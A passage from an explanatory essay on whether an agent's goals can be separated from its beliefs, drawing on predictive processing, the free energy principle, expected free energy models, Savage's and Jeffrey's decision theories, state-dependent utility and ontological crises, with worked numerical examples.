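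Junker and his co-authors also raise the old case of a donkey halfway between two equally attractive bales of hay. If the donkey's predictions of going left and going right are equally precise, it has no basis for choosing between them. This objection is weaker, because a decision theorist whose options have equal expected utility has the same difficulty, and a coin toss solves it for both.

Steven Byrnes, a critic of the free energy principle, also objects that revising a prediction and acting on one cannot be the same algorithm. When a prediction fails, the agent's senses immediately supply the right answer, but when an action goes badly, nothing shows the agent what it should have done instead. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* defends the principle by pointing out that perception and action are coupled, so researchers should study them together as well as apart. But it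 accepts that brains and machines almost always carry out the two processes separately, which reduces the "one currency" to a single equation that covers both.

### Writing a utility function as a distribution

A related mathematical claim is much easier to defend than the proposal that goals are predictions. Any utility function over a finite number of outcomes can be rewritten as a probability distribution without changing any choices. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2021), explained the conversion in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*.

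Wentworth's argument uses an idea from information theory. An efficient code gives likely outcomes shorter descriptions than unlikely ones, as Morse code gives a single dot to the letter E. The ideal length for an outcome of probability P(*x*) is −ln P(*x*), measured in nats, which is also the formula for surprise. In Wentworth's example of building a house, a code designed for a world that probably contains a house needs more symbols to describe a plot covered in piles of timber than to describe the finished building, so the builders shorten the description by putting up the house.

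To turn a utility function *u* into such a code, one raises *e* to the power of each utility and divides by the total, Z, so that the results sum to 1:

P(*x*) = exp(*u*(*x*)) / Z

If an agent assigns a utility of 2 to seeing red and 0 to seeing blue, the exponentials of those utilities add up to e² + e⁰ ≈ 7.389 + 1 = 8.389.

| Outcome | Utility | exp(utility) | Probability | Code length (nats) |
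|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 7.389 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 | 0.119 | 2.127 |

The code lengths differ by 2, as the utilities do, but in the opposite order. This holds in general because −ln P(*x*) equals ln Z − *u*(*x*). An action's average code length over its possible outcomes is therefore a constant minus its expected utility, so the action with the shortest average code has the highest expected utility. If an action gives red with probability *r*, its expected utility is 2*r* and its average code length is 2.127 − 2*r*.

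Different distributions can represent the same preferences, just as different utility scales can. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the distribution, because the constant cancels. Doubling the utilities to 4 and 0 changes the probabilities from 0.881 and 0.119 to 0.982 and 0.018, but an agent that minimises average code length makes the same choices with either pair. The value 0.881 therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale and shouldn't be read as a real quantity in the agent.

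The restriction to finitely many outcomes matters because the probabilities must add up to 1. If each extra paperclip adds one unit of utility and there is no limit to the number of paperclips, Z is infinite. Wentworth suggests leaving out the division by Z and tracking only the differences between description lengths, which still rank the outcomes.

The agent's goal is still distinct from its beliefs. The average code length of an action depends on both the agent's forecast of what the action will lead to and its target, the distribution made from its utilities. An agent that lives among blue walls may forecast red with a probability of 0.05 while its target gives red 0.881. If it used the target as its forecast for every action, each action would have the same average code length, 0.365 nats, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one over another.

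In a comment on Wentworth's post, Leon Lang asked whether an agent might still merge its goals and beliefs. The agent would wrongly assume that the world was already as it wanted, then change the world to make that prediction true. Lang wondered if this was what writers on predictive processing meant, and was unsure whether to believe it.

### Two versions of predictive processing

Junker and colleagues distinguish two versions of predictive processing, which suggests that only some of its theorists treat goals as predictions. In what they call optimistic predictive processing, the agent predicts that it will be fed, watered and warm, and these predictions drive its actions. The same predictions serve as both forecasts and goals, so they must persist even when the agent has evidence that it is hungry. In preference predictive processing, which they trace to a 2015 paper by Friston and others,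 the agent compares possible plans, or "policies", by how close each is likely to bring it to its preferred outcomes. It keeps those outcomes in a preference distribution, separate from its model of the world.

In standard models of the second kind, the agent's world model consists of two tables of beliefs. Matrix A links hidden states to observations, and matrix B links each state to the next under each action. A separate table, C, contains the agent's preferred outcomes. In *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* (2016), an agent explores a T-shaped maze, with a reward more likely in one arm and a cue that indicates which. Its A has seven rows for the possible observations and eight columns for the hidden states. It has four B matrices, one for each action, and the one for moving left changes the agent's location but not the reward's. Its C gives a very high value to finding the reward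 and a very low value to finding an arm empty. Such models often have two more tables, D for the agent's beliefs about its starting state and E for its habits, which favour policies it has chosen before in the same context.

To rank policies, the agent uses expected free energy. *Limb apraxia and active inference in the visuomotor pathways* distinguishes this from variational free energy, which takes account of the present situation but not the future. For a policy π, a common form is

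G(π) = KL[Q(*o* | π) ‖ C(*o*)] + average of H[P(*o* | *s*)] under Q(*s* | π)

Q(*o* | π) is the agent's forecast of its observations if it follows the policy, and the policy's risk is the divergence of that forecast from the preferred outcomes. H is entropy, the average surprise of a distribution, so the other term, called ambiguity, is large if the policy leads to states in which the agent cannot tell what it will observe. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) explains that risk can be measured by comparing either observations or hidden states with the preferences. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) also subtracts a term for novelty, the amount that the agent expects to learn about matrix A.

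The agent from Junker and his co-authors, which prefers red and learns that its surroundings are blue, can show how the terms work. If it has the preferences in the last table, it might choose among three policies. It can stay in a blue room where red appears one time in twenty, enter a room whose colour flickers at random between red and blue, or enter an unseen room that is equally likely to be permanently red or permanently blue.

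| Policy | Forecast of red | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the blue room | 0.05 | 1.83 | 0.20 | 2.03 |
| Enter the flickering room | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Enter the unseen room | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |

The agent favours policies with low expected free energy. According to Krupnik, the logarithm of a policy's probability is proportional to minus its expected free energy. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the agent enters the unseen room about 59% of the time, enters the flickering room 29% and stays put 12%.

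Swapping the numbers in C makes the agent prefer blue. Staying then has an expected free energy of 0.23 and becomes the best policy, although none of the forecasts has changed. A modeller could treat the rats that suddenly sought out salt in the same way. The loss of sodium would change C, but not A and B, which contain what the rats had learned about the lever. A defender of the optimistic version would have to say that the rats had always predicted that they would approach salt if they ever ran short of it. Such a prediction could be innate, but the brain would have to contain one for every need the animal might someday have.

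Expected free energy also contains Wentworth's translation. The two terms in the formula add up to the average code length of the observations under C, minus the information that the agent expects to gain about hidden states. The average code length is 1.13 for both rooms, but the agent expects to gain 0.69 from the unseen room and nothing from the flickering one. So the agent maximises expected utility plus a bonus for information, and the bonus can outweigh the preference. If the agent were 88.1% confident that the unseen room was red, its forecast would match C exactly and its expected free energy would be 0. A room known to be red would score 0.127, which is worse.

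This complicates the claim that C holds the agent's desires. An agent with no preferences would still seek information, so the formula for scoring policies adds a motive that is not in C. One could call curiosity a second desire that is, in effect, stored in the planner. Either way, an observer who read only C would mispredict the agent's behavior.

### Whether a preferred outcome is still a belief

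Supporters of the single-state view can point out that C is a probability distribution and that Friston describes its contents as prior beliefs. Junker and colleagues quote a 2022 textbook he wrote with Thomas Parr and Giovanni Pezzulo, in which a preference is a belief about what the agent expects to do and encounter. On that reading, the agent that prefers red believes, in some sense, that it is the kind of agent that sees red.

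Junker and his co-authors reply that "belief" in this literature is a technical word for any probability distribution over states. How the rest of the system uses such a distribution determines whether it should change to fit the world or the world should change to fit it. The agent uses C as a standard for choosing policies and does not change C when it learns about the colours around it. They conclude that C functions as a desire, even if it is called a belief.

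*Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) gives further support, apparently unintentionally. Its planner lets a designer specify preferences about some things, such as an object's shape and position, and not about others. Where the designer specifies none, the program sets the agent's preferences to match whatever it predicts will happen. The target is then identical to the forecast, so the risk is zero for every policy. In this program, then, an agent whose target is the same as its forecast doesn't care what happens.

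Merging goals with predictions is harmless in an agent that doesn't plan. Krupnik distinguishes reflexive active inference, which brings about a predicted sensation immediately, from active inference as planning, which requires a model of what future actions would lead to. A bacterium swimming towards food is reflexive because signals from its receptors pass directly to its molecular motor, and it cannot delay acting on them. A honeybee can watch another bee's dance to the end before setting out for the flowers. One state could plausibly serve as both goal and prediction in the bacterium, but the bee has to represent flowers it has not yet reached while staying where it is.

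Krupnik argues that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary. One argument he reviews is that some predictions are innate "first priors", fixed by the kind of animal one is, and that actions are desirable because they are expected to fulfil these predictions. This explains why animals of a species share certain goals. But his own account of planning uses expected free energy, which measures the distance between what the agent predicts and what it prefers. His account therefore still has two separate distributions, although he calls both of them predictions.

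### Beliefs and desires in a T-maze

Friston has now also co-authored a paper that gives the opposite description. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, April 2026) considers the dispute over whether beliefs and desires collapse into one class of expectations. It states that active inference "explicitly preserves this classical structure", with the agent's posterior over hidden states as its belief and its prior preferences over observations as its desires. The agent can believe it is in one state while wanting an observation it has not yet had, and the tension between the two drives its choice of policy.

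This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 statement that there is no essential difference between goals and beliefs. Both are probability distributions, but Van de Cruys and colleagues made the stronger claim that a single prediction moves between the two roles as its precision changes. The 2026 agent has a separate table for each role, and nothing moves between them. The later description is more accurate for the planning models that researchers actually build.

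Wilson and colleagues illustrate their account with a simplified T-maze. The agent can go left, right or down to a cue. One arm ends in cheese and the other in an electric shock, and each is equally likely to be on the left. Once the agent enters an arm, it cannot leave and keeps receiving whatever it found there. The cue reveals which side the cheese is on. The agent plans only one step ahead, so it cannot foresee that the cue will lead it to cheese. It goes to the cue anyway, because the cue offers one bit of information and the arms offer none.

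They measure the agent's control over its situation by its "empowerment", the most information its choice of action could carry about its next observation. At the start, this is 1 bit because left and right give the same fifty-fifty chance of cheese or shock, leaving the agent with two distinct options, an arm or the cue. Once it is trapped in an arm, every action has the same result, so its empowerment is 0. After visiting the cue, it can predict a different observation for each of its three actions, so its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

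From these figures, they propose that AI governance should rely less on physical constraints and more on changing agents' prior preferences (C) as agents gain empowerment, or control over their surroundings. An agent with no empowerment responds only to physical constraints. One with an intermediate amount responds to direct controls and to changes in its preferences. For an agent with the maximum amount, they recommend social and normative influences and other adjustments to its prior preferences.

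The maze simulation shows only that information gives an agent more control. Wilson and his co-authors fixed the agent's beliefs by hand at the true probabilities and put its preferences in a separate table, so they assumed that beliefs and preferences were separate. They did not change C in agents with different amounts of empowerment and compare the results with those of external controls, which the proposal would require.

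Wilson and his co-authors' measure deliberately leaves out preferences by assuming that the agent could choose any action. They note that if it counted only the actions the agent would take, an agent that loves cheese would always have an empowerment of 0. The result also depends on how a modeller divides up the observations. In a standard software package's version of the maze, the agent also observes its own position, which distinguishes left from right, and its empowerment is at the maximum from the first step. The same agent in the same maze would then call for a different kind of governance. The proposal also assumes that someone can find the agent's C. This is easy in a program with a labelled table, but the researchers hope to apply their method to AI systems of other designs, which may not have one.

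### A mechanism or a redescription

Nothing so far settles whether the free energy principle describes what happens inside an animal. Friston and colleagues call it almost tautological and compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which applies to every thrown ball but is not a guide to throwing one. In their view, the principle is a general description of things defined in a certain way, and evidence could refute only a theory that commits to a specific model of a specific creature.

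Junker and colleagues argue that what the free energy principle implies about goals depends on how it is interpreted. If it means that living things persist through mechanisms that reduce free energy, and that these mechanisms exclude desires, then there are no desires. Some of its defenders have accepted this conclusion, known as the "desert landscape". If the principle means only that any persisting system can be described as if it reduced free energy, then rocks, drops of oil and people all fit the description by entirely different means, and in people those means could include desires. *Enactive-Dynamic Social Cognition and Active Inference* similarly distinguishes realists, who expect to find the parts of the model in the brain, from those who treat the model as a tool for prediction.

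The weaker reading of the principle is better supported, since the mathematics applies to anything that fits the definitions. But on that reading, the principle has no bearing on whether goals can be separated from beliefs. Van de Cruys and colleagues insist that their account is highly testable once one specifies an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations. That may be so, but the testable content then comes from the specification, and the specifications commonly used for planning agents include C, a term for the agent's preferences.

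Byrnes gives the example of a lizard that moves to warm rocks when it is cold and to cool ones when it is hot. A biologist could say that the lizard has learned to seek a reward that depends on its temperature, or that it predicts a constant temperature and acts to make the prediction come true. *The reply to Byrnes* holds that choosing between such accounts is ordinary scientific work, and adds that active inference includes reinforcement learning as a limiting case. In that limit, the two accounts predict the same movements. Neither account settles whether the lizard's brain keeps its preferred temperature separate from its estimate of the current one. If an infection made the lizard seek hotter rocks while it still sensed the heat of each rock correctly, that would be evidence that the two are separate.

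## The case that probability and utility can be traded against each other

Wentworth's conversion changes an agent's utilities without changing its forecast. Decision theorists know of other conversions that change the probabilities and utilities together, so that someone who expected rain is redescribed as expecting sun, with all her preferences unchanged. If those conversions are legitimate, even a complete record of a perfectly coherent agent's preferences does not determine what it believes and wants.

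This case applies the uniqueness test under the best possible conditions, because the observer knows how the agent ranks any two options and the agent makes no mistakes. In the doughnut shop example, the people explaining the walk had seen only one route, and the walker might have been ignorant or tempted.

### Reading beliefs from bets

Suppose someone can win a prize by betting on either heads or tails in a coin toss, and she prefers to bet on heads. If the prize is worth as much to her after heads as after tails, she must think heads more likely. Savage defined comparative belief this way: a person thinks one event more likely than another if she would rather get the better of two outcomes when that event happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the axioms behind this definition. State Neutrality requires that learning which state is actual never changes her ranking of outcomes.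 Another axiom requires that the size of the prize not affect which event she would rather bet on. A third lets her compare any event with ever finer ones, such as long runs of coin tosses, so that her comparisons can be turned into numerical probabilities.

Everyday outcomes violate State Neutrality. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so a bet that pays a glass of lemonade is worth more if it pays out in hot weather. A decision theorist can respond by redefining the outcome as "lemonade in hot weather". But Savage also assumed that people have preferences among all possible assignments of outcomes to states, including one that delivers lemonade in hot weather on a cold day. The more specific the outcomes, the more of these nonsensical acts a person has to rank. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu (2018) obtained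 essentially the same theorem as Savage while assuming only two constant acts (acts that have the same outcome in every state), so the theory doesn't need his full assumption.

The next example drops the assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Two farmers each choose between vines, barley and rice. The first thinks dry and wet summers are equally likely, and sells at a fixed contract price. The second gives a dry summer a probability of 0.25, but sells on the open market, where the same harvest earns three times as much after a dry summer as after a wet one. The second farmer's utilities are twice the first's in a dry summer and two thirds of the first's in a wet one.

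| Crop | First farmer: dry (0.5) | Wet (0.5) | Expected utility | Second farmer: dry (0.25) | Wet (0.75) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vines | 10 | 3 | 6.5 | 20 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Barley | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| Rice | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |

The farmers agree about every crop, and would agree about any other act, because in each state the difference in their utilities cancels the difference in their probabilities. In general, an observer can choose any nonzero probabilities for the states and rescale the utility in each state to compensate (Tsakas 2025, *Belief identification by proxy*).

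A forecast does not make the farmers choose differently either, if they agree about how reliable it is. Suppose the weather service predicts drought, which it does twice as often before dry summers as before wet ones. The first farmer's probability of a dry summer rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and the second's from 0.25 to 0.4. Vines, barley and rice are now worth 7.67, 6 and 3 to the first farmer, and 9.2, 7.2 and 3.6 to the second. The second farmer's figures are all 1.2 times the first's, so the two farmers still make the same choice. The café lights could make the two women choose differently only because their preferences already differed and one of them would have gone into a café she knew to be open.

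A change that affects only the utilities does separate the farmers. If the second farmer signs a fixed-price contract like the first's, vines, barley and rice become worth 4.75, 6 and 6.75 to him, and he switches from vines to rice. An observer who had assumed that he believed the odds were even and already had fixed prices would have expected the contract to make no difference.

So this freedom differs from the freedom to put Bangkok's utility at 0.75 or at 4, although some theorists have treated the two alike. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) describes an early view that assuming an outcome is worth the same in every state is only a convenient normalisation, because all the rival pairings of probabilities and utilities predict the same choices among acts. Tsakas replies that people want to know someone's beliefs for reasons other than predicting that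 person's choices. For example, an investor asks a property expert about future house prices to guide her own purchases, and does not care whether the expert is about to buy a house.

Savage's axioms do not protect the investor, because they guarantee only that the expert's preferences fit some utility function that gives each outcome the same utility in every state. That function may not be the expert's own. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, shows how badly this can go wrong with a case that the economist Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's version, he is a surgeon and she wants his professional opinion, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the result. If she lives, a sum of money *x* has a utility of *x* for him. Baccelli considers four ways her death might change the utility of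 money for him.

| If she dies, he would be | Utility of *x* | His actual probability of success | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √*x* | 1/2 | It depends on the stake |
| Ascetic, preferring less money | −*x* | 2/3 | Failure is less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated, indifferent to money | constant | 1/2 | Success is certain |
| Downhearted, enjoying money half as much | *x*/2 | 1/2 | Success has a probability of 2/3 |

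The first two husbands violate Savage's axioms, so the theorist at least has a warning. Suppose the cautious husband can bet either that the operation will fail or that it will succeed and a lottery number with a one-in-five chance will also come up. The второй bet has a probability of 0.1 of winning. For a stake of 100 he prefers the second bet, because 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × √100, but for a stake of 9 he prefers to bet on failure. The devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy all the axioms and still mislead the theorist. A wife who relied on the devastated husband's bets would go into the operation thinking it safe, although he believes she has an even chance of dying. Savage admitted to Aumann that "the problem is serious", and said he would live with it until something better came along.

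### Jeffrey's theory

Savage supposed that a person can value an outcome without consulting her beliefs. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, makes a strong case against this. One of Savage's own examples of an outcome was a refreshing swim with friends. But how good the swim is depends on how likely the swimmer is to get cramp, and how bad the cramp is depends on how likely it is to drown her. In Jeffrey's theory, this chain of dependence never ends, because Ethan Bolker, the mathematician who worked out the theory's axioms, assumed that every proposition divides into more specific ones. No utility is therefore independent of beliefs.

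The theory requires less of the agent than Savage's does. She only ranks propositions, and never has to imagine gambles such as a coin toss that determines tomorrow's weather. Besides ordering and continuity, Bolker needed two axioms, averaging and impartiality. Averaging requires that if A and B exclude each other, "A or B" rank between them. Impartiality concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose she is indifferent between A and B and prefers C to both. If she is also indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", she must think A and B equally likely, since otherwise one of these disjunctions would give her a better chance of C than the other. The axiom requires the test to have the same result for every choice of C. Jeffrey defended it by saying "the axiom is there because we need it".

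An agent who satisfies the axioms has preferences that fit a probability function P and a utility function U, but many other pairs fit them too. Bolker proved that the alternatives are exactly these:

P′(X) = P(X) × (*c*U(X) + *d*)

U′(X) = (*a*U(X) + *b*) / (*c*U(X) + *d*)

The numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* must meet three conditions:

- *ad* − *bc* is greater than 0.
- *c*U(T) + *d* = 1, where T is a proposition that is bound to be true.
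- *c*U(X) + *d* is greater than 0 for every proposition X that the agent ranks.

The first condition preserves the ranking, because U′(X) − U′(Y) equals (*ad* − *bc*) × (U(X) − U(Y)) divided by two positive numbers. The second makes the new probabilities sum to 1, and the third keeps them positive. If *c* is 0, then *d* must be 1, and the conversion is the familiar change of scale. Any other value of *c* also changes the probabilities.

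Suppose an agent thinks two possible worlds are equally likely and assigns them utilities of 1 and −1. (Strictly, each "world" is a broad proposition that can be divided into narrower ones.) Let *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 1.

| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The good world | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| The bad world | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| One or the other | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

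The ranking is the same, but the redescribed agent looks like an optimist. She thinks the good world is three times as likely as the bad one, and would dislike the bad one three times as much as she would like the good one. With *c* = −0.5, she looks like a pessimist who gives the good world a probability of 0.25. If she cares only about which of the two worlds is actual, *c* can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the good world can have any probability between 0 and 1. We therefore could not tell from her preferences whether she had optimistic priors of the kind some predictive processing theorists attribute to the brain.

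The conversion can even reverse which of two things she thinks is more likely. If the good world has a probability of 0.4 and a utility of 1.5, and the bad world has a probability of 0.6 and a utility of −1, converting with the same four numbers as before changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3.

To see why this works, we can draw each proposition as an arrow from the origin, with its probability as the horizontal distance and its probability times its utility as the height. In the equal-odds example, the good world's arrow ends at (0.5, 0.5) and the bad world's at (0.5, −0.5). Joining two incompatible propositions with "or" adds their arrows, which here gives (1, 0). An arrow's slope is the proposition's utility, so the agent prefers arrows with higher slopes. The conversion adds half of each arrow's height to its horizontal distance, which moves the tips to (0.75, 0.5) and (0.25, −0.5).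 The arrows still add up correctly, and their slopes stay in the same order. Preferences fix only that order, not which direction on the page counts as probability, except that no arrow may point left, since that would mean a negative probability.

Probability and utility can even exchange roles to some extent. An ordinary change of scale sets the original utilities at 1.5 for the good world and 0.5 for the bad world. The new probabilities, 0.75 and 0.25, are then the old probabilities multiplied by these rescaled utilities.

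Still, the conversion has limits. It can't change the probability of a proposition exactly as good as T, because *c*U + *d* equals 1 for that proposition. For example, if the agent has no stake in a coin toss, her confidence that the coin will land heads stays the same. Nor can a conversion make all the utilities equal, since *ad* − *bc* would then have to be 0. After any conversion, the agent still has a probability function and a utility function that differ from each other. The mathematics allows the boundary between goals and beliefs to move, but it doesn't support the idea that a single state serves as both.

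The kind of preference the theory describes also matters. Broome imagines a game against a twin who thinks much as you do. If you both act nicely you get 5 each, and if you both act nastily you get 1 each. If only one of you is nasty, the nasty one gets 7 and the other 0. If you are 90% sure that your twin will do whatever you do, Jeffrey's weighted average gives acting nicely a utility of 4.5 and acting nastily 1.6, although acting nastily earns more whatever your twin does. Broome concludes that the theory works as an account of which things it would be good to find true, even if it fails as an account of what to do. Inferring preferences of Jeffrey's kind from an agent's choices would therefore require further assumptions.

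### Probability as a measure of caring

Some writers accept that preferences don't determine how to divide probability from utility, and conclude that probabilities were never really beliefs. Wei Dai, in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, considers four things the weights on possible worlds might mean. If only one world is real, they could be beliefs about which one it is. If all possible worlds are real, they could be beliefs about which one the agent is in, or they could measure how much the agent cares about each. If some worlds are more real than others, the weights could measure how real each one is.

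Dai leans towards treating the weights as measures of how much someone cares about each world, because the weights people have before seeing any evidence look arbitrary, and arbitrariness is more acceptable in values than in beliefs. One popular proposal is to give more weight to worlds that a short computer program could generate. But a program's length depends on the machine that runs it, and someone who knows nothing about the world has no grounds for picking one machine over another.

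*Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* uses the example of a biased coin, where giving heads a probability of 90% means caring nine times as much about futures in which the coin lands heads as about those in which it lands tails. This seems to imply that people with different beliefs merely care about different futures and that none of them can be wrong, a conclusion the essay tries to avoid. The idea has a precedent in the philosophy of physics. On Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* argues that a person who knows this has nothing to be uncertain about, but should care about all her future branches, and that the probabilities in decision theory can measure how much. The argument is stronger there than in Dai's case because the branches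 come from a physical theory.

One of Dai's readers objected that if the weights are up to us, we might as well care only about worlds where everything goes well. Dai replied that if a conclusive argument showed all possible worlds to be real, anyone who still refused to put all their money into lottery tickets would already care more about some worlds than others, and apparently more about the simple ones. This describes most people fairly well, but it doesn't explain what would be wrong with someone who did buy the tickets. The ordinary view explains the mistake as a false belief about the chances of winning.

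Dai's reading also has trouble with evidence. Someone who cares nine times as much about heads, and then sees the coin land tails, stops giving weight to the heads worlds. Beliefs change in this way, but it would be odd for a value to do so. Dai regards this updating as an approximation to updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a complete plan using its original weights and does not revise them as evidence comes in. Weights that evidence never changes do look more like a goal. But the agent still needs ordinary beliefs, because it must work out what its plan would lead to in each world, and it can get that wrong.

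### What it takes to fix the division

Jeffrey's theory does single out one probability function for an agent whose utilities have no upper or lower limit. The quantity *c*U(X) + *d* must be positive for every X, and if U takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values, this is possible only when *c* = 0. Most other theories rule out such utilities because of the St Petersburg game, in which a prize doubles with every toss until a coin lands heads, giving the game an infinite expected value. Jeffrey's theory can allow them because, under it, people can't build gambles with probabilities of their own choosing. But the agent must have a very special kind of preferences. They must do more than lack a best and a worst prospect, and Broome finds it unclear what else they would need. The result doesn't apply to the warehouse robot, whose scores run from 0 to 10. It also doesn't help with the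 farmers or Mr Smith, whose probabilities can vary because the worth of money varies between states.

James Joyce proposed a more direct repair in 1999. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought Jeffrey's theory was right not to derive a unique probability function from preferences, and he suggested adding a second ranking, of how confident the agent is in each proposition. With suitable axioms for both rankings, the probabilities are unique and the utilities are fixed up to the usual choice of scale. In the two-world example, a single comparison is enough to fix the probabilities. If the agent is equally confident of the good world and the bad one, P′ must be 0.5 for each, so *c* is 0.

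With Joyce's repair, an observer can no longer hope to learn everything from preferences. Economists have traditionally held that behaviour directly reveals only preferences, which may be one reason they have largely ignored Jeffrey. The repair also assumes that the agent's confidence is distinct from its preferences, so a philosopher who denied that beliefs and desires are distinct would not accept it as neutral. In 1998 Richard Bradley reached the same uniqueness without a second ranking, by having the agent also rank conditional propositions such as "if it rains, the match is off". His method uses only preferences, but it requires the agent to have many more of them.

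Economists who want to separate probability from utility using only choices have tried other kinds of data. Some ask people how they would choose if each state had a specified probability, but this evidence is hypothetical. Others observe how much effort a person makes to bring a state about, which doesn't help once it is settled whether the state occurs. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) argues that a solution is possible even when the person has no influence over the outcome. He had argued in an earlier paper that any complete solution requires preferences that go beyond choices.

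Tsakas's method uses choices about a second event, the proxy, in which the person has no stake. Suppose a man is paralysed by a nerve disease, and his wife is indifferent between buying and declining an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If money were worth the same to her either way, her indifference would mean that she gives his recovery a probability of 0.90. But she probably values money more if he recovers and can enjoy it with her. Now suppose he joins a trial that gives him a 50% chance of getting a new drug and otherwise a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which he took, so the treatment can serve as the proxy. The researcher can then offer her some bets on the drug that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he does not.

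Suppose the bets show that she would assign the drug a probability of 0.80 if he recovered and 0.40 if he stayed paralysed. She also knows that the drug's overall probability is 0.50. The probability of recovery must then be 0.25, since 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.50.

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

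If he gets the placebo, she thinks he has a one in ten chance of recovering (0.05 out of 0.50). Since a placebo doesn't affect his chances, that is also what she believed before anyone mentioned the trial. Now that we know this probability, we can work out her utilities from her attitude to the insurance policy. A dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

The same method would determine *c* in Jeffrey's theory. Given either world, the agent doesn't care about the proxy, so the conversion doesn't change the proxy's probability within each world. But it changes how likely each world is, and therefore the proxy's overall probability, which the researcher already knows.

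The method depends on assumptions that the wife's choices cannot confirm. The researcher must assume that she has no stake in the treatment once she knows the result, that she accepts the announced 50%, and that her belief given the placebo is the one she started with. If the first assumption holds, her choices can show that she thinks the drug makes a difference, which the method also requires. Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in statistics, which replaces an assumption that is hard to defend with an easier one. If she might believe in placebo effects, the researcher can instead use a gene that half of all men carry and that is known to affect recovery. Using a proxy seems a real improvement on assuming that she values money equally whether or not her husband can walk. But the method cannot establish that there is a fact about what she believes, because Tsakas assumes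 from the start that she has an actual belief to measure. He notes that readers who reject this assumption can treat the resulting probability as a definition of her belief.

Someone who thinks that beliefs are real states can accept all the mathematics and say that preferences are only incomplete evidence about beliefs. This is clearly true of the farmers, who have different contracts and different expectations about the summer, however similar their choices are. But an account of belief then can't rely on choice alone. It has to identify what makes something a belief, and an observer needs other evidence, such as what the person says, how she came to think it, or what is inside the machine.

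A robot that stores its beliefs and goals under separate labels meets this demand. The warehouse robot gives the left aisle a 0.9 chance of leading to a charger that scores 10. If an engineer changes these numbers to 0.45 and 20, their product is still 9 and the robot drives as before. But if the robot updates the probability from its trips, the 0.45 will rise back towards 0.9 while the 20 stays the same, so the engineer can tell which number is the belief even without the labels. If training had left the robot with only the product, she could still describe it as having a belief and a goal, but nothing inside the robot would determine how to split the 9 into a probability and a utility.

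## The case that learning mixes goals with knowledge

Engineers train most capable agents rather than setting their probabilities and scores by hand. Training favours any set of numbers that works, whether or not it stores beliefs and goals in different places. So some researchers who accept that the two can be separated in theory doubt that learning keeps them separate. One reason is that an agent's goals are about things it represents only as parts of its world model. Another is that storing what follows from a goal and a belief takes less memory than storing both.

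### Goals about things in a model

When someone sees a tree, the brain infers it from light reaching the eye. Statisticians call a quantity inferred in this way a latent variable. Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that people's values are mostly about latent variables, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, rather than patterns of light. He adds that people care about the true values of these variables, not only their own estimates. For example, someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, even if they never find out.

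If people care about the real world, their values should depend on its actual state. But people had values before anyone had heard of quantum fields, so those values can't take a complete physical description as their input. They take the objects in a person's model of the world, and some of those objects may not exist. Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy. A machine that tries to help her by adopting her model will predict the world badly. If it uses a better model, which has no variable for the happiness of ghosts, it can't represent what she wants. The pointers problem is to find out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in an agent's model.

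Asking her to rank possible futures has the same difficulty. If the machine shows her pictures of each future, she will rank one low if she sees a mass grave, but she will miss killings that the pictures don't show. The machine may conclude that she only wants massacres hidden. If it describes its possible actions instead, she may not have the concepts to judge them, just as a medieval farmer could not have judged a plan for genetic engineering.

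The problem shows that goals fail the content test, but they could still pass the other tests. Suppose a man leaves out food for his grandmother's ghost, then becomes convinced there are no ghosts. He may still prefer a world with a contented ghost to one with a hungry one, but he now gives both worlds a probability of zero, so the preference no longer affects what he does. A Humean can say that the man's beliefs have changed but his goal has not.

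That answer works because the man's model can still represent ghosts. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers agents that replace the model itself. De Blanc imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that doesn't mention atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything, and it cannot rank outcomes until the goal is redefined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects that a model contains. An agent that could never change its ontology would avoid such crises, but it would not be very capable.

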